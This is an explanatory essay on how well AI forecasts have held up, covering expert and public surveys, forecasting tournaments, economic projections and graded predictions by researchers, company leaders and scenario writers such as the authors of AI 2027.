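AI Impacts, a research project, has put longer-term questions to much larger groups of researchers who publish on AI. In its 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the next survey, in 2023, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers put that date at 2047 (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). The estimate moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

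Such a large shift suggests that the researchers' dates were never very firm, and the effect of question wording confirms it. AI Impacts also asked the 2023 respondents when all human occupations would be fully automatable. Their answer was 2116, 69 years later than their date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The two dates ought to be similar, since such machines should be able to do every job. In 2022, the date for automating all occupations had been 2164. AI Impacts also found that researchers gave later dates when a question named a year and asked for the probability than when it named a probability and asked for the year.

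These surveys provide better checks when they ask about specific abilities. In 2023 the researchers thought there was at least an even chance that by 2028 an AI system could download a language model and fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose) without help. AI systems could do this early. The RE-Bench tasks include fine-tuning a small language model, and by 2026 Epoch AI was giving agents entire research projects on training methods. But an ability that arrives two years before its even-odds date isn't much of a surprise, and the forecasts of when machines will outdo people at everything remain untested.

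### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel in June 2025 to answer questions about AI every month for three years. Asking the same people each time can show how forecasts change as events occur more precisely than surveying different people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

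The public generally expected less from AI than the experts did. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. Experts predicted a score of 75% on the main part of FrontierMath by 2030, and the public predicted 50%. Both figures now look far too low, since GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of the benchmark's hardest tier. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Different kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, which is little support for the common idea that economists doubt AI while the industry believes in it.

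The institute asked experts what percentage of panel members would say in 2030 that the world most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most things. The average answer was 23%. The institute's first report wrongly described this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, even though no expert thought it had any real chance of being the most popular choice. Critics pointed this out in November 2025, along with the smaller problem that some summaries left out the words "most closely match". The institute corrected the report.

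In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the panel's first survey, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers. Panel members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

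| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average impact by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Longest software task AI does with 80% success by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and nearly caught up with them, while the public hardly moved. Most individuals (74%) stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in that case expected it around 2050. The question was about the probability of a majority, which avoids the earlier confusion.

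People who expect more from AI also tend to like it more. About 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

The two rows about software tasks refer to METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would take. The figure for 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 18 days, one model passed the public's forecast for the whole year and accounted for most of the rise the experts expected. The survey closed three days later, so a few people may have seen the new figure before answering, which would make the forecasts look better than they were. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger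 models, so the final figure for 2026 will probably be above all three medians.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven unsolved problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025, when the panel estimated how soon AI would solve another or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of experts put the chance for 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

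On 8 September 2026, an internal OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The median expert's three forecasts therefore earn Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. The same event settled all three, so they aren't separate failures.

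The institute then asked its superforecasters whether anyone would solve another Millennium problem before the end of 2026, and they put the probability at 10%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

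Giving the second event a 10% chance was more reasonable than it sounds. Only a few months of the year remained, few of the world's hardest problems are solved in any given quarter, and an event with a 10% chance can still happen. But the forecasters also underestimated AI on the olympiad, Cybench and the time horizon, and a well-calibrated group should sometimes overestimate it. They did so slightly on SWE-bench Verified, but their underestimates were more numerous and much larger.

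Whether a forecast counts as wrong can depend on the resolution criteria. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires an AI system "operating independently" to settle a Millennium problem and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the median answer of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge worked with Claude, so the Riemann proof may not count as independent, and peer review of either proof could take a long time. The Navier–Stokes proof was enough to meet the panel's looser criterion, "substantially assist", so dates from the two questions can't be compared.

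### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems now score about as well as superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of forecasting questions. Metaculus runs regular contests between its professional forecasters and AI bots. The team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in the summer of 2026. The 2026 gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

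Neither result shows that AI systems predict AI progress better than people do, since only a small part of these contests concerns it. The results do give researchers another cheap point of comparison. If a bot is as accurate as an expensive panel of experts, the panel is mainly useful for its explanations.

### The American economy in 2030

The most important questions for claims about AI's impact concern the whole economy, and their outcomes are not yet known. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked about the economy in general and about a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks while being as cheap and reliable.

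| Median forecast for 2030 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| GDP growth per year if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Share of adults in the labour force | 61% | 61.1% | 62% | 62% |

GDP growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, total factor productivity growth about 1%, and 62.6% of adults were in the labour force at the start of 2025. All four groups therefore predicted almost no change. The economists' prediction seems hard to reconcile with their view that there was a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI could do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days.

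Part of the explanation is that the rapid scenario raises the economists' average growth forecast by only about 0.1 points, because they gave it a 14% chance and expected it to add only 0.8 points to growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarises the economists' own explanations, which mostly concern delay. The economists pointed to the slow start of electricity and computers, and to the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. They also expected an ageing population and trade wars to offset some of the gain.

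Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they expected different economic effects from very capable AI, and much less because they disagreed about how capable AI would become. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's abilities, so the 14% may well be too low. But correcting it would not resolve most of the disagreement, and no tournament has yet tested whether experts understand how AI's abilities turn into economic output. In METR's first trial, the nearest evidence, economists expected AI to speed up the programmers, but it slowed them down.

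The 2022 tournament showed that a prediction of almost no change is hard to beat, and the economists' 2.5% growth forecast is already higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected. Such forecasts are weakest at turning points, which simple rules always miss. The economists seem to allow for this in their wide ranges. When the researchers combined those ranges, the middle 80% of possible growth rates ran from 0.7% to 4.6%, and from 1.2% to 6.4% in the rapid scenario.

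About 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and those who did were younger and more often European than the invited economists. Reweighting the economists' answers to correct for this changed the results little, but it can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as a stronger interest in AI.

### What the public expects for jobs

Polls suggest that the public worries about AI reducing jobs. In a Pew Research Center survey of US adults in August 2024, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. The public in Karger's survey seems much calmer. Its median forecast is that 62% of adults will be in the labour force in 2030, the same share as in February 2026, and 60% in 2050.

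These answers conflict less than they seem to. Pew's question covers 20 years, and people would give the same answer whether they expected AI to eliminate one job or 50 million. The labour force includes people who are looking for work, so its size can stay level while unemployment rises. People may also expect others to lose the jobs, since American employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues thought AI would slightly increase employment at their own firms. But 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists, which fits the fear of job losses better than the calm forecast.

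The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect slower hiring more than mass layoffs. In 2025 the median expert predicted that white-collar employment in the United States would grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert also expects people with a year's experience or less to remain a small share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies. Some of the experts named AI as a reason. Payroll records will eventually show whether the hiring forecasts were right, but they may not show whether AI was the cause.

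## Predictions by company leaders, scientists and scenario writers

When company leaders and scientists make predictions in speeches and interviews, they rarely specify what would count as being right, as forecasting tournaments do in advance. Someone has to decide years later what a prediction meant, and whether it is judged correct often depends on that decision.

### Herbert Simon's deadlines

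In a speech on 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won a Nobel prize in economics, made four predictions for the next ten years. He wrote the speech with Allen Newell, and a journal published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The wording below comes from Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

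| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra in 1996, and AI systems proved far more famous results in 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | Unclear, because Simon did not say which critics or how many |
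| "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs" or of statements about them | Did not happen |

At least three of the four predictions missed their ten-year deadline, and the one about chess came true 30 years late. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon still called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is a fair view of where computers were heading, but it ignores the deadline.

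Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) dates it to 1956, and AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online catalogue of failed AI forecasts, dates it to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early predictions, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1976, 1980 or 1985, and machines could not do all human work by any of those years.

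Muehlhauser also found that people usually quote the sentence without its context. Simon was predicting what machines would be able to do, and did not expect them to take every job. He went on to argue that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, such as face-to-face services and operating earth-moving equipment.

Some famous predictions may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said that a robot that could barely manage straight corridors could explore the moon.

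### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. His reason, as quoted in The New Republic, was that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he added, "It might be 10 years". He was therefore predicting that this would happen by 2021, or possibly 2026.

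The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in the ten years since then, and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its staff of radiologists by 55%, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

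In May 2025 Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said that his prediction had concerned only image analysis, and that it had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The narrower claim has held up fairly well. AI tools now interpret some kinds of image as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* (2026). But the claim doesn't support the advice that came with it, which was to stop training radiologists. Somebody who began training in 2016 could expect to work into the 2050s, so that advice made sense only if the job was going to disappear. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, also distinguishes the prediction from the advice, and calls the prediction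 "extraordinarily poor on the face of it".

Hinton had predicted what AI would be able to do, but that ability did not determine how many radiologists would be employed. Besides reading scans, radiologists consult with other doctors and perform procedures, and Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made imaging faster and cheaper. AI could still have affected hiring, since hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without it.

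A trainee doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions, and American hospitals are now short of radiologists.

### Code and agents at work

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that within twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026, but Amodei did not specify whose code he meant.

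In October 2025 Amodei said that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. The share was lower across the industry. It was 50% at Google that autumn, and the professionals in Sonar's survey put theirs at 42% for the year. Different definitions of AI-written code can't plausibly explain the gap between 42% and 90%. Most listeners would have taken Amodei's prediction to mean programmers in general, so it failed.

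Amodei also warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, or by 2030. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has since argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. Because the warning is phrased with "could", no outcome would prove it wrong, though listeners tend to hear it as a forecast.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change the output of companies. Programmers started using agents in large numbers, but most of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed around the end of 2025 had noticed no effect on productivity. A generous reading could count Altman's prediction as correct because of a few software companies, but it failed if "companies" means companies in general.

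In October 2025 Altman announced a goal with a firmer date, an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and said OpenAI might totally fail to reach it. He did not say what an intern has to be able to do. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but not research that experts would accept, and without a definition it is unclear whether such agents would count as interns.

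### Sceptics with deadlines

Sceptics' forecasts also fail, although fewer of them come with dates. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt's 2025 reply to the scenario *AI 2027* (described below), predicted that by the end of 2027 AI still would not generate "important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident". One of the scenario's own writers agreed with that prediction. Lunt mainly expected language models to plateau.

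Lunt's prediction failed more than a year before its deadline. By November 2026, AI systems had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down and that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and nobody could call either proof an accident. Many of Lunt's other predictions, including that Chinese spies won't steal an American model's weights, can't be checked until the end of 2027.

In 1961, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could not translate because translation requires intuition, which he said they can't have. Muehlhauser found the argument weak even for its time, and computers now translate well.

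### How the writers of *AI 2027* graded themselves

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-writers published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. They gave numbers and dates for many of its events, and graded their predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

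They gave each quantity a pace multiplier, which is 1 if the quantity moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. In the scenario, for example, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so its value grew at a little under half the predicted pace.

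Other predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

The writers put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Applying that pace to the rest of the story means dividing the predicted waiting times by 0.65. The scenario's final year, which runs from 21 to 33 months after publication, would then run from 32 to 51 months after it. This moves the takeover of coding to December 2027 and the arrival of superhuman AI to mid-2029. Because the writers expected growth in computing power to slow, they pushed both dates back further, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

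The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the writers averaged within each category first and then across categories. This gave 58 to 66%. The mean of all 15 predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%.

The results differ because computing power accounts for seven of the 15 predictions but only one of the five categories. If those seven predictions all scored 100% and the other eight, two in each remaining category, all scored 50%, the average would be 73% across predictions but 60% across categories. The writers' choice to average by category is sensible, since the seven predictions about computing power are not independent tests of the scenario. It also counts in their favour that this method gave them the lower score.

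The blog Second Thoughts objected that the most important prediction had done far worse than the average. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and that speed-up had advanced at only 17% of the predicted pace. In the comments, two of the scenario's writers replied that they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in April 2025. They said the figure was low mostly because they had corrected that starting point, and that the speed-up had since grown at roughly the rate they expected. This is a good reason not to read 17% as the rate of progress, but a lower starting point still delays everything in the scenario that depends on the speed-up.

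An error in a published prediction can distort its comparison with results, even when the measurement is correct. METR's time horizon for software tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace of the scenario writers' central model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had published, which contained an error.

In August 2026 the writers regraded the scenario. They estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace and used 75% for their own forecasts, up from 65% in the earlier grading. Part of the rise is real, since AI companies' revenue had kept growing faster than in the scenario. But the writers had also dropped some expired predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench and several on computing power that had mostly come true. Because the two grades cover different sets of predictions, the rise does not show that progress sped up by that much.

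### Other people's grades for *AI 2027*

An independent tracker, run by one person in Hamburg with the help of AI agents, sorts 53 of the scenario's predictions into six groups. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Its headline figure was 51%, the share that were confirmed, ahead or on track. The table shows this figure beside the writers' own results.

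| Grader and method | Result | What the percentage means |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, February 2026, average of categories | 58–66% | Speed compared with the scenario |
| Writers, February 2026, average of 15 predictions | 75% | Speed compared with the scenario |
| Writers, August 2026, updated set | 70–90% | Speed compared with the scenario |
| Tracker, out of all 53 | 51% | Share of predictions doing well |
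| Tracker, leaving out the 9 not yet testable | 61% | Share of predictions doing well |
| Tracker, leaving out the 13 emerging ones as well | 87% | Share of predictions doing well |

The tracker's 51% and the writers' 65% are not comparable because they measure different things. Every prediction in a scenario could eventually come true even if events moved at half the predicted speed.

The forecasting company FutureSearch helped with the timeline forecast behind the scenario but expected slower progress than the scenario's writers did. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters listed parallels between the scenario and real events. For example, a model in the scenario becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic reported the same of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

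Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, the leading lab sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety, whereas in reality the Pentagon designated all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk and a judge blocked the designation. FutureSearch's forecaster acknowledged that a story is hard to score because nobody can count how many details were right. The review lists far more matches than misses, though it notes that China has played almost no part so far. Despite the many matches, the forecaster moved the expected arrival of superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

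The scenario's writers did not regard it as the most likely future. One of them placed it at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning about a 20% chance that events would move faster. Progress at 65 or 75% of the scenario's pace did not much surprise that writer.

### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It argued that by 2027 AI models could do the work of an AI researcher, that companies would build trillion-dollar computing clusters, and that the US and China would race each other.

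Two reviews of Aschenbrenner's essay appeared around its second anniversary, and they disagreed about its worst mistake. The first was published in March 2026 by a reader who had Claude compare the essay's claims with the evidence and Gemini look for errors. Revenue was listed as the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had expected $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the most generous estimate at the time of the review was $60 billion.

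The second reviewer graded eight claims in mid-2026. Three were on track (the abilities of models, the growth in computing power and the scale of investment), two were open and two were too early to judge. The reviewer marked one wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade, because Chinese open models were three to six months behind the best closed ones. The reviewer mentioned the revenue shortfall but did not grade it.

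Calling the revenue forecast a miss seems harsh, because most forecasters at the end of 2024 expected far less growth than occurred. Someone who predicted $100 billion when the actual figure was $60 billion understood the trend better than almost anyone.

The grade for Aschenbrenner's prediction about open models depends on how his essay is read. On a narrow reading, he claimed only that the very best models would remain closed, which is true. The reviewer graded the broader claim, that secrecy would give the US a lasting lead, because the essay's policy proposals rely on it. The reviewer also listed what evidence would change each grade. This grade would return to "open" if the gap between open and closed models exceeded about 18 months for two generations in a row.

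### The *State of AI Report*'s record

Since 2018, the annual *State of AI Report*, led by investor Nathan Benaich, has ended with predictions for the following year, and each new edition grades the previous one's. According to the State of AI Report (2026), 33 of the 69 predictions graded so far were correct, 13 were partly correct and 23 were wrong. The success rate is 48% if only fully correct predictions count, 57% if partly correct ones get half credit and 67% if they get full credit.

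Only two of the ten predictions made in 2025 were fully right, the worst result of any year. Five were partly right, compared with eight of the 59 from earlier years. Because half were only partly right, the grade for 2025 depends mostly on how generously the report's own writers grade. They publish a justification for each verdict and never edit a prediction after publication, so outsiders can dispute the grades.

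A 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because the predictions did not come with probabilities. It would be excellent for events that each had a 10% chance and poor for near-certainties. The writers say they prefer unlikely events, which is plausible, but nobody recorded how unlikely each one seemed at the time.

Many of the failed predictions were right about the direction of change but too early. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China within a year. That had not happened by 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A sceptical prediction, that investment in humanoid robots would tail off because the robots had not found a market, also failed.

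Up to the 2024 edition, the writers scored 75% on predictions about what AI companies would do and 38% each on investment and geopolitics, with half credit for partly correct predictions. Investment and geopolitics had only four predictions each, so one more correct prediction would have raised either score to 63%.

This resembles Hinton's mistake, in which a technology arrived but people did not respond as predicted, but it isn't a general rule. Model abilities mostly arrived later than *AI 2027* predicted, while revenue and several developments in security and politics came earlier. A *Planned Obsolescence* review of forecasts made in December 2024 likewise found them somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Customers can buy a tool within weeks, whereas employers take much longer to reorganise their staff around it.

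The State of AI Report's scorecard includes a prediction, still open for 2027, that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on models when both have equal time and computing power. These fixed conditions will make the prediction easier to grade than most others about AI researchers.

### Experts, non-experts and a misread column

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 published predictions of when AI would match human intelligence, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date. The dates varied widely, and experts' dates were often 50 years apart.

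Past predictions did not support the popular theory that experts expect AI to arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The theory that AI is always predicted to be about 20 years away fit better. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's.

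That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was made. In that column, "expert authority" meant roughly that somebody had relied on expert intuition without giving further reasons. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

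Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, and people working on human-level AI expected it soonest. They may know more, or people who expect it soon may be more likely to choose that work. The data are sparse, and they show which groups were more optimistic, not which were right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, still repeated the original finding nine years after it was corrected, as evidence that AI forecasters have a poor record.

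The collection is also a biased sample of what people expected. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the entries in a cleaned-up version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Most early AI researchers published no forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that optimists were more motivated to write one down.

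Some cautious predictions from the same period were accurate. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that first-rate machine translation would require some grasp of meaning and might take significant innovation. He also thought machines smarter than people were a long way off. Muehlhauser thinks a careful investigator in the 1960s would probably have sided with Shannon over Simon, but writers on AI's history quote Simon far more often. Catalogues such as AGIRecord, which collect only failed forecasts, make the field's record look worse than it was.
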